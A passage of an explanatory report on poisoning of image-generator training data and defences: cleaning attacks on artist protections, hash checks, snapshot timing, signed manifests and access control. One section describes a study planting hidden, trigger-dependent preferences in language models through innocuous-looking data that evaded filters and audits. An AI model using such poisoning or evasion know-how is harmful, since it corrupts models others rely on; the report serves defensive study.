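Some of these protections were already weak. By blurring the pictures, an attacker could reproduce 63 per cent of the faces protected by UnGANable. VINE held up fairly well against the image-to-image models, but cropping 0.7 per cent of the picture reduced detection to 7 per cent. The result for Mist is also less impressive than it looks, because CLIP ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1 per cent of the images, and the researchers had only 19 protected paintings to train on.

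Neither Nightshade nor Glaze was among the six. Nightshade also makes small changes to pixels, so the same cleaning might work on it. It might also fail, because the open models begin by encoding the picture, which is the step that Nightshade attacks. If the poison makes the cleaning model's encoder represent a dog as something like a cat, the model may add cat-like features to the dog.

Research on other protections supports this concern. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, encoded protected pictures and decoded them again, then measured

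M(x, Dec(Enc(x)))

where Enc and Dec are the generator's encoder and decoder, and M is the difference between two pictures. An encoder that represents a picture properly should return nearly the same picture. The protections they studied, which aim to prevent fine-tuning on a few images, disrupted this.

Xu and colleagues used the finding to design a cleaning method that adjusts the encoded picture until it matches the visible one. It outperformed three general cleaning methods, but the team assumed that the person cleaning the pictures knew the generator, though not the protection tool. Knowing what a poison disrupts can therefore help even without examples of it. Comparing pictures before and after encoding and decoding might also help filter out Nightshade images, since a picture of a dog that the encoder represents as a cat should look different once decoded, but Xu and colleagues did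 not test this.

Cleaning also changes good pictures. Pleimling and colleagues found that people often judged images made with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o to be better pictures of cats than those made from unprotected photographs. When GPT-4o cleaned a watermarked picture of a white tiger in a crown, the result was visibly a different picture. A developer who cleaned a whole dataset this way would partly be training on images generated by another company's model. Lee and colleagues avoided this by retraining the encoder to resist perturbations, which leaves the pictures unchanged.

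### How the tools' makers have replied

The makers of Glaze have responded to two earlier cleaning methods. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it. The other method adds noise, then uses a model that removes noise while enlarging the picture. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team released version 2.1, claiming it was more resistant, and reported that both methods reduced picture quality because they destroyed information. *GLEAN* presents its own removal method, trained on pictures made with version 2.1, and describes the results as promising.

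An update can therefore protect new pictures for a time, but it also gives people trying to defeat the protection new examples to work with. It can't help with pictures that an artist posted before the update, since other people may already have copies. The objection about quality matters most to someone who wants to imitate an artist's fine detail, and less to a developer who can discard the damaged pictures and use millions of others.

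Shan and colleagues defend Nightshade by arguing that a detector has to run on millions or billions of images. They also regard detection as a partial success, because it keeps the artist's picture out of training. Two of Nightshade's creators, Ben Zhao and Haitao Zheng, told Scientific American that protecting artists in the long term will require clearer copyright law.

In the University of Cambridge's June 2025 announcement, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers behind LightShed, says they want to help develop tools that can withstand stronger attacks. The researchers don't present themselves as opponents of the artists. They release the code only on request and only for research, so a company would probably have to build its own version.

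### Poison that the filter has not seen

A tool for artists has to be public, so developers can always use it to make training examples for a detector, but a malicious attacker has no reason to publish their tool. LightShed's result is therefore good evidence that a developer can detect images made with the Nightshade app, but weak evidence that a developer could detect a private attack that uses a different method.

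An attacker who knows the filter can also design pictures to pass it, as Wu and colleagues did with their mislabelled pictures. Adapting to a cleaning model seems harder, because a protection has to survive whatever the model redraws, while poison aimed at a filter only has to get a good score. Pleimling and colleagues included their cleaning model when calculating new UnGANable perturbations for 17 faces, and cleaning still defeated about 83 per cent of them. Cleaning also reduced detection of adapted SIREN marks from 99 per cent to zero.

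The most worrying result for filters comes from language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, using training text that never mentioned it. They told one model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that contained a telltale word or that another language model judged to favour the country. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. A second model trained on these answers often named the United Kingdom when asked for its favourite country.

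The researchers tested eleven defences on the data. In one, a language model that knew the target and the method looked for poisoned answers. In another, a language model rewrote every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training. For comparison, it also includes the result of removing a random tenth of the data.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed filter | Every answer rewritten |
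|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed filter flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned answers, although similar filters found all the poison in a standard backdoor dataset. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the strongest defences marginal, which understates the effect of rewriting. Rewriting cut the rate for Stalin by about three quarters here, and the rate for Reagan from 78 to 24 per cent in a smaller version of GPT-4.1. But none of the defences stopped the attack consistently.

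The attacker in these experiments had far more control over the training data than someone who posts pictures online. Every example was poisoned unless the researchers state otherwise. Success also depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. The attack is therefore impractical for a web publisher but plausible for a company that supplies an entire dataset.

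Draganov and colleagues tested only language models. The closest equivalent for an image generator would be a supplier of generated pictures or machine-written captions, both of which developers already use. A hidden preference may not pass through pictures in the same way, but the result shows that a filter can fail even with a full description of the attack if no single example looks wrong.

### Checking the finished model

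A developer who can't rely on filters can also inspect the model's cross-attention maps after training. These maps show which parts of a picture the model links to each word. Shan and colleagues compared the maps of Stable Diffusion 2 before and after training it on 200 poisoned samples. The map for "hat" had the outline of a hat before the poisoning and of a banana afterwards. Such a map can help explain a fault, but the developer has to know which word to examine, and could find the same problem by prompting the model for a hat.

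Backdoors are harder to find by auditing a finished model, because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger. Draganov and colleagues tested several audits on finished language models. In one, they asked each model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and used another model to check for problems. The second model reported a problem in every test of a model with an ordinary hidden preference, but also in 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. Petri, an automated audit tool, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

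They also built versions in which the preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Direct questions were much less effective at exposing these, probably because the auditor had no reason to mention Reagan. Auditing an image generator is difficult for the same reason if the developer doesn't know the trigger.

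## Checking that downloaded data has not changed

A developer needs only a record of the original image to check whether it has changed since the dataset's maintainer saw it. Unlike a filter, which has to recognise something about the poison, this check works without knowledge of the attacker's method. It stops anyone who replaces pictures on an expired domain, however well they disguise the replacements.

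The maintainers of several large image indexes now publish the hashes needed for this check. But the check also discards many good images, because websites often change their pictures for harmless reasons. The most popular downloading program doesn't run the check unless the user turns it on.

### How the hash check works

When the maintainer of an index collects an image x, they run the file through a cryptographic hash function H, such as SHA-256. They publish the result, H(x), beside the image's address and caption. A user who later downloads a file x′ from that address applies one rule:

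keep x′ only if H(x′) = H(x)

Suppose the maintainer recorded the hash of the kennel club's spaniel image in 2021. If the domain's new owner serves a cat image in 2024, the hashes differ and the user's program discards it. The program would also discard the original spaniel image if a few pixels had changed. To get past the check, the attacker would need a harmful file with the recorded hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make one for SHA-256. The attacker can still keep the spaniel image out of the dataset, but it had already become unavailable when the domain lapsed.

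The check does not detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer hashed it, such as a picture the artist posted with Nightshade applied. The defence also relies on an honest maintainer, because anyone who can edit the index can change an address and its hash together.

### The cost in harmless changes

Carlini and colleagues used CC3M to measure how much data the check would discard, because they had the original files from 2018. When they downloaded the dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who enforced the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62 per cent of the images still online, and kept a third of the original dataset.

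Most of these changes were probably harmless. Websites re-encode, crop and resize their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions, and any such edit changes the hash. The researchers had already looked for past attacks on CC3M and found only a squatter's advertisements and two domains that still had their original owners.

Discarding so many good images can also help a different attacker. A web publisher who posted poisoned images before the maintainer collected them can keep the files unchanged so that they all pass the check. If 62 per cent of the other images fail, the poisoned share of the dataset rises by a factor of about 2.6.

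A developer might avoid most of the loss by discarding an image only if its hash has changed and its domain has a new owner. In CC3M, only three domains with more than ten images seemed to meet both conditions, so this rule would probably have kept nearly all of the 1.8 million images. But it would miss an attacker who broke into a working website, and looking up the owners of millions of domains takes time. Carlini and colleagues used this combination to look for past attacks, but nobody seems to have tested it as a defence.

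### Why a perceptual hash is easier to fool

A perceptual hash keeps more of the harmlessly altered images. A typical one shrinks the picture to a small grey version and records its broad pattern of light and dark as a string of 64 bits. Resizing or re-encoding the picture changes few of these bits, so the user accepts a download if

number of bits that differ from the recorded hash ≤ τ

where τ is a limit that the user chooses. A higher limit keeps more good images but also gives an attacker more room.

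Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until it has an acceptable hash. Small changes could make the cat picture's hash match the spaniel's while the cat still looks like a cat. Clean-label poison may not need this adjustment. An attacker who finds an old copy of the spaniel picture could add a Nightshade perturbation, which mostly alters fine detail that a perceptual hash is designed to ignore.

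A perceptual hash would still catch a domain squatter's advertisement or an image swapped by someone who didn't know about the check. It is useful for keeping accidental changes out of a dataset, but a developer shouldn't count on it against a skilled attacker.

### Which datasets publish hashes

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the weakness and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. The table shows which datasets have hashes of the image files themselves.

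| Dataset | Hash of each image | When it became available |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub and PubFig | Cryptographic | Before the warning |
| CC3M, Conceptual 12M and LAION-400M | Cryptographic | After the warning |
| The three parts of LAION-5B | Cryptographic | After the warning |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual | Before the warning |
| DataComp CommonPool | Cryptographic | In the metadata described in 2023 |
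| MMC4-FF, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb | None | – |

The three datasets without hashes came out in 2023, after Carlini and colleagues first circulated their results. DataComp's makers took up the idea. Their paper, *DataComp* (2023), lists a SHA-256 hash among the details supplied with each image and describes it as a "safeguard for data poisoning". According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), CommonPool's makers downloaded 16.8 billion samples to build it and released an index of 12.8 billion. Because they had downloaded the files, they could hash the same images that they had filtered.

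A hash can reveal only changes made to an image after the hash was computed, which is a problem for datasets that added hashes after release. Nobody saved the original LAION-400M files, so its hashes must come from a later download, made after many of the images had changed. If a maintainer hashes a changed image, the check will accept that version and reject the original.

For LAION-5B the gap is shorter. LAION (2024), the organisation behind the dataset, says it computed the hashes in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. It had assembled the dataset from web crawls up to September 2022. LAION doesn't say whether it hashed files it had kept or downloaded them again. If it downloaded them again, and an attacker had replaced a picture that winter, LAION would have hashed the replacement as the original.

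In 2024, LAION also compared the same hashes with lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse images and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. It released the revised index, which has 5.5 billion entries, as Re-LAION-5B. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes the index as holding a hash of each image file alongside its address. A maintainer could remove known poisoned files in the same way, although a copy that differed by one byte would not match.

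Carlini and colleagues say LAION used the hash function SHA-256, but LAION mentions MD5 and SHA1, two older functions. *Trainwreck* (2023), which presents an attack on image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 because an attacker might add bytes to a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. That warning probably overstates the risk from someone who buys a lapsed domain, because there is no known practical way to match the MD5 hash of a picture that somebody else made. But a web publisher can easily make two files with the same MD5 hash, and could then post the harmless one, wait for the maintainer to hash it, and replace it with the poisoned one.

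### Whether users turn the check on

Publishing hashes protects only the people who check their downloads against them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, but only one script per dataset could verify them. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program.

Most people download larger datasets with img2dataset, so Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to it. The check is off by default. The tool's documentation suggests it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that the check rejects some good images, but doesn't mention lapsed domains or poisoning.

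By default, the program computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of each file it downloads, but doesn't compare it with anything. A user who forgot to turn the check on could compare the hashes afterwards if the index also has SHA-256 hashes. If the index has only MD5 hashes, the user may have to download everything again, because the program normally resizes each picture to 256 pixels square and keeps only the resized version.

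LAION's hashes protect only users who turn on hash checking. For those users, the hashes ensure, as LAION says, that no unknown image can enter a training set assembled from its links. DataComp says its script downloads images with img2dataset, so its SHA-256 hashes help only if the script or the user turns on verification. There appears to be no count of how many users turn on these checks.

Some published hashes don't cover the pictures. For example, Oh and colleagues released hashes of the captions they wrote for about 490 million images. A user can use these to detect a changed caption but not a changed picture. LAION-5B had a similar gap at first, when one of its releases included hashes of only the address and caption text.

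Developers can also check files carefully without checking for poisoning. *Theia* (2026) describes a program for downloading 100,000 images from Incidents1M, an index of pictures of disasters and accidents. The program guards against incomplete files and error pages saved as pictures, and it tries another address whenever a download fails. These precautions confirm that a complete picture arrived, but they would not detect a poisoned one, because an attacker's server would also supply a complete picture.

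### Random order and delay for Wikipedia snapshots

Hashes don't help against frontrunning, in which the attacker edits a page just before a snapshot, because the snapshot already contains the bad edit when anyone first hashes it. Carlini and colleagues suggest making snapshot times harder to predict, or giving volunteers time to repair the page before the snapshot becomes final.

Wikipedia copies its articles in order of their identification numbers. If it shuffled them, an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for the whole snapshot to be sure of success. Let Δ be the time volunteers take to remove the edit and L the length of the snapshot. An edit made at a random time then misses the copy with a probability of about

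1 − Δ/L

If the average repair takes 2.5 hours and a snapshot takes 24 hours, roughly 90 per cent of articles would be protected. Carlini and colleagues put the share at 89.5 per cent. An English snapshot already takes almost a day, so the change would add little time.

The estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to restore the edit after volunteers remove it. The repair time may also be too low, because the same study's figures imply that about one in ten reversions takes more than a day. Those slow reversions alone would bring the average to at least 2.4 hours, before counting the 22 per cent or so that take between an hour and a day.

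It is also hard to say how much better a random order would be than the present one, because the estimates for the two rest on different assumptions. A random order would leave about 10 per cent of articles open to attack, more than the 6.5 per cent that the researchers estimated for the current schedule. But the 10 per cent is an average, while the 6.5 per cent is a deliberately low estimate that counts every doubtful edit as a failed attack.

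A delay is the more thorough defence. Wikipedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a set time, apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then release it. Corrections would be limited to trusted moderators because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. On the English Wikipedia, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits reverted in time from 50 to 90 per cent.

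These percentages leave out bad edits that nobody noticed. An attacker could also choose articles with little activity or a language with few moderators, where repairs take longer. Waiting would do little against a picture with a Nightshade perturbation, because a volunteer looking at it would see nothing to repair.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues say they told Wikipedia about both defences, but don't report that Wikipedia adopted either.

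### Storing the images in one place

If a dataset's maintainer stores and distributes the images, users don't have to return to each website to download them. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence against split-view poisoning, but consider it unrealistic for most large web datasets because of cost, privacy and copyright problems. At DataComp's largest scale, the images take up 450 terabytes, compared with 3 terabytes for the basic index.

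Using only public-domain images avoids the copyright problem. *Public Domain 12M* argues that a dataset of links would need regular monitoring to be as stable as its stored copies. Storing the images also means that the dataset's maintainers pay for bandwidth instead of the original websites, many of which belong to public institutions.

Even a centrally hosted dataset can change. When the maintainers of Public Domain 12M have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. This keeps the dataset the same size, but two people who download it a year apart may get slightly different sets of images. They need version numbers or hashes to know whether they have the same data.

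With a central copy, users no longer have to trust the current owners of thousands of domains, but they must trust everyone who can write to the maintainer's storage. The Hugging Face tokens that Lasso found in 2023 would have let a stranger alter 14 datasets at their official source. An image may also already have been harmful when the maintainer copied it.

### Agreement between independent websites

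A general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could accept an image-text pair only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control several of them.

Suppose each copy of a picture has a probability p of being on a site that the attacker controls. If the sites are independent, the attacker controls all k copies with probability pᵏ. In LAION-400M, 0.71 per cent of the images were on expired domains. Even if an attacker bought all of those domains, requiring two copies would reduce the share of images exposed to the attacker to about 0.005 per cent.

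The sites may not be independent. One person can own several, and websites of the same age may lapse together. An attacker could also create new sites that agree with one another. People can also repost a poisoned picture in good faith, for example when fans share an illustration that the artist treated with Nightshade. Agreement between sites is therefore weak evidence that a pair is harmless.

The rule would also exclude a photograph that appears only on its owner's website, and such photographs may be the main source for unusual subjects. Copies on different sites often differ in size, so the developer would need a perceptual comparison to match them, and an attacker can try to fool that comparison. Carlini and colleagues leave the details to future work.

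### Public logs of what a dataset contains

A dishonest maintainer, or someone who has broken into the maintainer's account, could give one company a different index from the one everyone else receives, with hashes that match the poisoned images. Every file would then pass the company's hash check. To expose this, Carlini and colleagues propose a public record of each index, modelled on certificate transparency.

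Certificate transparency protects the certificates that browsers use to confirm which website they have reached. The companies that issue certificates record them in public logs. Anyone can add entries to these logs, but nobody can delete one without being noticed. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

A dataset log could work in the same way. The maintainer would hash every entry, which consists of an address, a caption and an image hash. A program would then hash these hashes in pairs, repeating this until a single hash remained, and the maintainer would publish that final hash in the log. Changing even one caption would change the final hash, so a user could compute it from their own copy and compare the two. To check a single entry in an index the size of Re-LAION-5B, they would need only about 33 other hashes, because reducing 5.5 billion entries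 to one hash takes 33 rounds of pairing.

A log would also help people check unofficial copies. A Hugging Face user had uploaded what appeared to be the original LAION-5B index. Hugging Face disabled access to it, and the notice there, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to the revised index. Someone who had downloaded such a copy could use the log to find out whether it matched any version that LAION had released.

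A log can prove that two users received the same index and that nobody rewrote an old version afterwards, but not that the captions are true or the images harmless. A poisoned entry would stay in the record along with the good ones, though an investigator could later see when it first appeared. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar log for downloading programs, so that a programmer couldn't slip a malicious version to selected users. No large image dataset appears to have such a public log yet.

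### Signed records attached to images

C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, applies earlier than a dataset's hashes, when a picture is made or edited. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a digitally signed record to the picture. The record includes a hash of the image and can list the device or program that made it and any later edits. If someone changes the pixels without adding a new signed entry, the image no longer matches the record.

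In principle, this could let developers keep images that have been changed harmlessly, which a maintainer's hash can't distinguish from poisoned ones. For example, a website that resized a signed photograph could add a signed entry saying so, and a developer could then accept the new version.

A valid signature shows only who signed the record and that the image hasn't changed since. An artist or an attacker with a certificate could apply Nightshade to an image and then sign it. The signer's statements in the record may also be false. A developer still has to decide which signers to trust, and a trusted signer can make mistakes or lose control of a key.

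An attacker can also delete the record and post the image without it. This wouldn't look suspicious, because many websites remove these records from uploads and most images on the web never had one. A developer who rejected every unsigned image would lose most of the available data.

Developers who use these records have to check them before resizing or re-encoding the pictures, because either change breaks the match between picture and record. They can sign records of their stored files separately. For now, C2PA is probably most useful for pictures from a known supplier, such as a photo agency that signs its images before delivery, because the developer can require a valid signature from that agency.

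## Controlling who can write to training data

A hash reveals a changed file only if the attacker can't also change the recorded hash. In a developer's own storage, access control determines who can change either one. Good controls can stop a thief with a stolen password, or a faulty program, from altering approved images unnoticed, but they don't protect against images that were already poisoned when the developer collected them.

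The case for these controls is based on how the attacks work and on expert advice, not on measurements of how much poisoning the controls prevent.

### Who may write, and where

Every other control depends on people and programs proving their identity before they can write anything. People might use a password and a code from their phone, while programs use tokens. This stops strangers, such as anyone who found the link to Microsoft's storage account, which required no login. It also stops a thief who has only the password. A stolen token is harder to deal with because the system accepts anyone who presents it. If tokens expire after an hour, the thief has little time to use one.

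Employees also need to know whose storage they are writing to. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how a researcher set up Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations. People from those organisations asked to join and uploaded models, which the researcher could then have replaced with malicious versions.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. A storage system can grant permission to read, add, change and delete separately. A downloading program only needs to add pictures, a captioning program needs to read pictures and add captions, and a training program needs to read both. None of them needs permission to change existing pictures, so an attacker who takes over one of them shouldn't be able to change any. *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide from the American research organisation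 RAND, applies the same idea to training runs, which only authorised users should be able to start or modify.

Organisations often grant much more than this. MITRE cites an investigation by the security company Trend Micro that found more than 8,000 private software registries exposed on the internet, about 70 per cent of which allowed writing. AI agents can make the problem worse if they inherit broad permissions, so MITRE advises that an agent acting for a user should never have permissions that the user lacks.

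A developer can also keep incoming and approved data in separate areas. Contractors, suppliers and download programs can write only to the incoming area. Once the filters have run, one program copies the accepted files to the approved area, and only that program can write there. This stops contractors and suppliers from adding files that bypass the filters, or from changing a picture after it has passed them. The copying program becomes an obvious target, so its code and permissions need the most protection.

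ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires separate environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls to enforce the separation and least privilege. It allows training data only in those environments but exempts publicly available data, probably because that data doesn't need to be kept secret. Public images used for training still need protection from changes.

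In write-once storage, a program can add a file but can't overwrite or delete one. An edited picture is saved as a new version, and the original remains. This stops an intruder or an employee from replacing approved pictures, unless they can turn the protection off, as a storage administrator often can. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from three other countries, recommends this kind of storage where feasible. Under its advice, even a permanently resized or cropped picture is saved as a new entry with a record of the change.

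This protection does little if the training program always uses the latest version of each file, because an attacker can add a malicious new version. The developer has to specify the exact versions to use. The developer also needs a way to delete illegal files, such as the abuse images whose links LAION removed from its index.

Requiring a second person's approval stops one dishonest employee, or an attacker with one stolen account, from changing approved data alone. A similar rule for training code might have stopped the intern at ByteDance.

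An approver can't examine every picture. If a batch of one million new images includes 1,000 poisoned ones and the approver looks at 500 chosen at random, the chance of seeing even one poisoned image is about 39 per cent, and an image poisoned with Nightshade would look normal anyway. Reviewing a summary of what changed is more useful. If a task that should only have added captions has also replaced 1,000 pictures, the approver can tell that something is wrong without opening any of them.

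### Signed manifests

A manifest is a list of every file in an approved dataset, with a hash of each. A digital signature protects the list itself. The person or program that approves the dataset uses a private key to compute a signature s from the manifest M:

s = Sign(private key, H(M))

When training starts, the training program makes two checks:

Verify(public key, H(M), s) = true

H(xᵢ) = hᵢ for every file i

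Here H is a cryptographic hash function, xᵢ is a file in storage, and hᵢ is the hash that the manifest lists for it. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The program should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, or an attacker could add images without changing the existing ones.

The manifest has to cover the files that the model actually learns from, including the captions and any stored latents.

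A signed manifest prevents someone with write access to the storage from changing approved data unnoticed, but it doesn't protect against anyone who can get a poisoned image approved.

The NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who later changes it sign the new version. It also advises developers to verify the database's certificate whenever a training run uses the data. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database. Aborting is expensive, so a developer under pressure may be tempted to drop the failed files and continue. This removes the files known to have changed, but the attacker might have altered something else that the check doesn't cover.

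### What a thief could do with a stolen token

Suppose a developer stores 100 million approved images, and a thief steals a captioning program's access token. The token includes permission to change images, which the program doesn't need. The thief uses it to replace 1,000 images with versions that look the same but are poisoned with Nightshade.

The replaced pictures make up only 0.001 per cent of the store, but they could be enough to spoil an unusual concept. If pictures related to "alien" are as common as in LAION-Aesthetic, the store has about 12,000. At the 2 per cent ratio that Shan and colleagues measured for Nightshade, about 240 poisoned pictures would be enough. "Anime" would take about 720, which the thief could also manage, but "dragon" would take about 2,080. These numbers are rough because the researchers measured the ratio on a dataset a hundredth of this size.

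The thief can search the store for rare concepts and choose which pictures to replace. All 1,000 replacements also remain, because the filters have already run. At MONET's rate of one image kept in 28, an attacker who publishes pictures on the web might need 28,000 of them collected for 1,000 to remain.

If the token is read-only, the storage system rejects every replacement. The thief can still copy the images and find out which concepts are rare, which could help with a later attack through a website.

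If the token allows writing and the signed manifest is under separate control, the thief can replace the pictures, but the check at the start of training finds 1,000 files with the wrong hash before any model has learned from them. The developer can then cancel the token, restore the pictures and look for other changes.

Checking every file is affordable at this scale. At the average file size in DataComp's largest collection, 100 million images take up about 3.5 terabytes, which a system that reads one gigabyte a second could check in about an hour. A developer who checks only a random sample of n files, when m of the N files have changed, finds at least one changed file with a probability of about

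1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

A sample of 10,000 files gives the developer a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 replaced pictures, and a sample of 300,000 gives a 95 per cent chance. If the thief had replaced only 240 pictures, the developer would need to check about 1.25 million files for a 95 per cent chance.

The developer should also ensure that files do not change between the check and the moment the training program reads them. A training run can last for weeks, so an attacker who still has access could replace pictures after the check. The developer can prevent this by checking each file as the program loads it, or by training from a copy that nobody can change.

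An unsigned manifest gives no protection if it is in the same store as the data and the thief's token can rewrite it. The thief computes new hashes for the 1,000 replacement files and writes them into the manifest. Every file then matches, and training proceeds on the poisoned data.

If the manifest is signed, the thief can edit it but can't sign the new version, so the check still fails. It is therefore most important to keep the signing key separate from the data. A developer loses this separation by keeping the private key in the same store, or by running a program that automatically signs any manifest it finds there. The thief could also replace the public key if the training program reads it from that store. Even without the private key, the thief could put back an old manifest, with its valid signature and the files it lists, which could restore pictures that the developer had removed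 as harmful. To prevent this, the training settings should name the required version of the manifest, and the token shouldn't allow changes to those settings.

### Logs and rollback

A log records which account changed which file and when. It doesn't stop a change, though it may deter an employee who expects an investigation. It is most useful after a theft or an alarm, when the developer needs to know what else the same account changed.

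An attacker who can edit the log can hide the evidence, so the log belongs in a system that storage administrators can't write to. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only record of data changes, which helps prevent any single party from manipulating the data undetected. The log records which account made a change, but not who was using the account. In the example, it would show that the captioning program made the replacements, and the developer would have to find out who was using the program's token.

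For web data, ETSI says that developers should record the address of each scraped page and the time they obtained the data, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected their dataset. It recommends this because developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If someone later reports a malicious website, a developer with these records can find every image that came from it.

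Rollback means returning to an earlier version. Restoring the pictures is easy if the developer has kept the originals, but that doesn't repair a model that has already learned from the replacements. Shan and colleagues found that further training on clean data may not repair it either. The developer therefore has to return to a copy of the model from before the poisoning and redo the training done since then.

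Developers can use the log to work out which copies of the model are safe. If a stolen token was first used to change pictures on 3 March, a copy saved on 2 March can't have learned from those changes. If a web publisher poisoned an image, the developer needs to know when the training program first used it, which may be long after the crawler collected it. ETSI says operators should be able to restore a known good state. Rollback can limit the damage from any kind of attacker, but only if somebody notices the damage while a good copy still exists.

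### What each writer can still do

A developer's data passes through the hands of people with very different permissions, some of whom work elsewhere.

| Writer | Main controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Page owner | None on the page itself; the developer can filter or refuse what it collects | A poisoned picture that passes the filters |
| Dataset maintainer | Signed releases, fixed versions, hashes of every image and caption | The maintainer signs data that was already harmful |
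| Repository account | Two-step login, short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, approval for new versions | People download a malicious version before anyone notices |
| Captioning contractor | Can add captions to the incoming area but can't change pictures; a second model checks a sample | False captions that seem plausible |
| Storage administrator | A second person approves changes to permissions; another team keeps the signing key and logs | Two people cooperate, or one person secretly controls both accounts |
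| Training engineer | Read-only access to approved data; a second person reviews code and settings | Small changes to sampling or training code that the reviewer misses |

The storage administrator is the hardest insider to control, because the job often includes the power to change everyone else's permissions. If the administrator can't sign a manifest, and the person who signs it can't change the data, a thief has to take over both accounts to change the data and sign a matching manifest. If each account had a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of both being stolen would be 0.01 per cent. The thefts often won't be independent, because both people may log in through the same system, and whoever controls that system can impersonate either one.

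A training engineer can do damage without changing any image. An engineer can change the training settings so that the program uses a few poisoned images more often, which increases their influence. An engineer with access to the finished weights can also plant a backdoor without using the dataset. The settings and the weights therefore need the same protection as the images.

### Why permissions don't bind a page owner

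The system that stores a file enforces the permissions on it. The developer's rules therefore don't apply to a dog breeder's photograph until a copy arrives, and then the developer can only accept or refuse it.

Stricter permissions inside the company don't keep out poisoned pictures that it collects from public sources. Suppose attackers have posted 1,400 poisoned pictures that ended up in the training data, and an intruder has planted another 100 in storage. Perfect internal controls would keep out only the 100. If 1,000 are enough for the attack, the model will still learn the false association.

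The NSA acknowledges that web-crawled data has no trusted curator to catch malicious edits and no original version to hash. But its advice isn't entirely consistent. It recommends using only authoritative sources as far as possible, yet describes decisions about which web domains to trust as "ad-hoc and insufficient". For crawled images, it repeats the suggestion by Carlini and colleagues to accept only image-text pairs that appear on many websites.

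It also advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists. A large developer could argue that it has the resources to check, but a student or small company that followed the advice would have to do without most web images.

### Accepting only vetted or licensed contributors

A developer can extend its control by accepting pictures only from people it knows. A contributor who has signed a contract and provided bank details for payment has more to lose than an anonymous web publisher. The developer can reject that person's future pictures, remove the earlier ones and perhaps sue. It can also limit how many pictures of one concept each person may supply. If an attack on "alien" needs 240 poisoned pictures and each contributor can supply only ten, the attacker needs 24 accounts.

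Vetting contributors doesn't prevent every attack, because an honest contributor can lose control of an account or unknowingly submit somebody else's poisoned picture. The NSA recommends that developers consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier could certify this in good faith while selling poisoned data that nobody has discovered.

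Limiting the sources of training data makes the dataset smaller and less varied. GPIC, which used only openly licensed images, started with roughly one ninetieth as many images as Mage-Flow. Licensing doesn't account for all of the difference, because the two projects had different aims and budgets. A limited set of sources may contain few pictures of an unusual animal or a local festival, and the model will probably draw those badly even if nobody poisons the data.

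A smaller dataset can also be easier to poison, because it contains fewer correct pictures to offset the poisoned ones. If 0.104 per cent of images relate to dragons, a dataset of 1.2 billion contains about 1.25 million of them, and at the 2 per cent ratio an attacker would need about 25,000 poisoned pictures. In a dataset of 100 million, the attacker would need only about 2,080. Vetting would therefore have to make each poisoned picture at least 12 times harder to place before it gave a net benefit against this attack. Vetting may well achieve this, but nobody has tested the 2 per cent ratio on datasets of either size.

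Adobe's image generator, Firefly, is a test of how much control licensing provides. According to Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* (2024), Adobe said it had trained Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its database of hundreds of millions of licensed images, and promoted the model as a "commercially safe" alternative to generators trained on scraped pictures. But some of the training images came from other AI generators, including competitors such as Midjourney.

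The Decoder puts the AI-generated share at about 5 per cent and says that contributors had uploaded the pictures to Adobe Stock for sale. Adobe's access controls hadn't failed; iMore quotes an Adobe employee as writing that "we decided to include this content" in the commercial version of Firefly. MarketBeat (2024) reports that some employees had disagreed with that decision.

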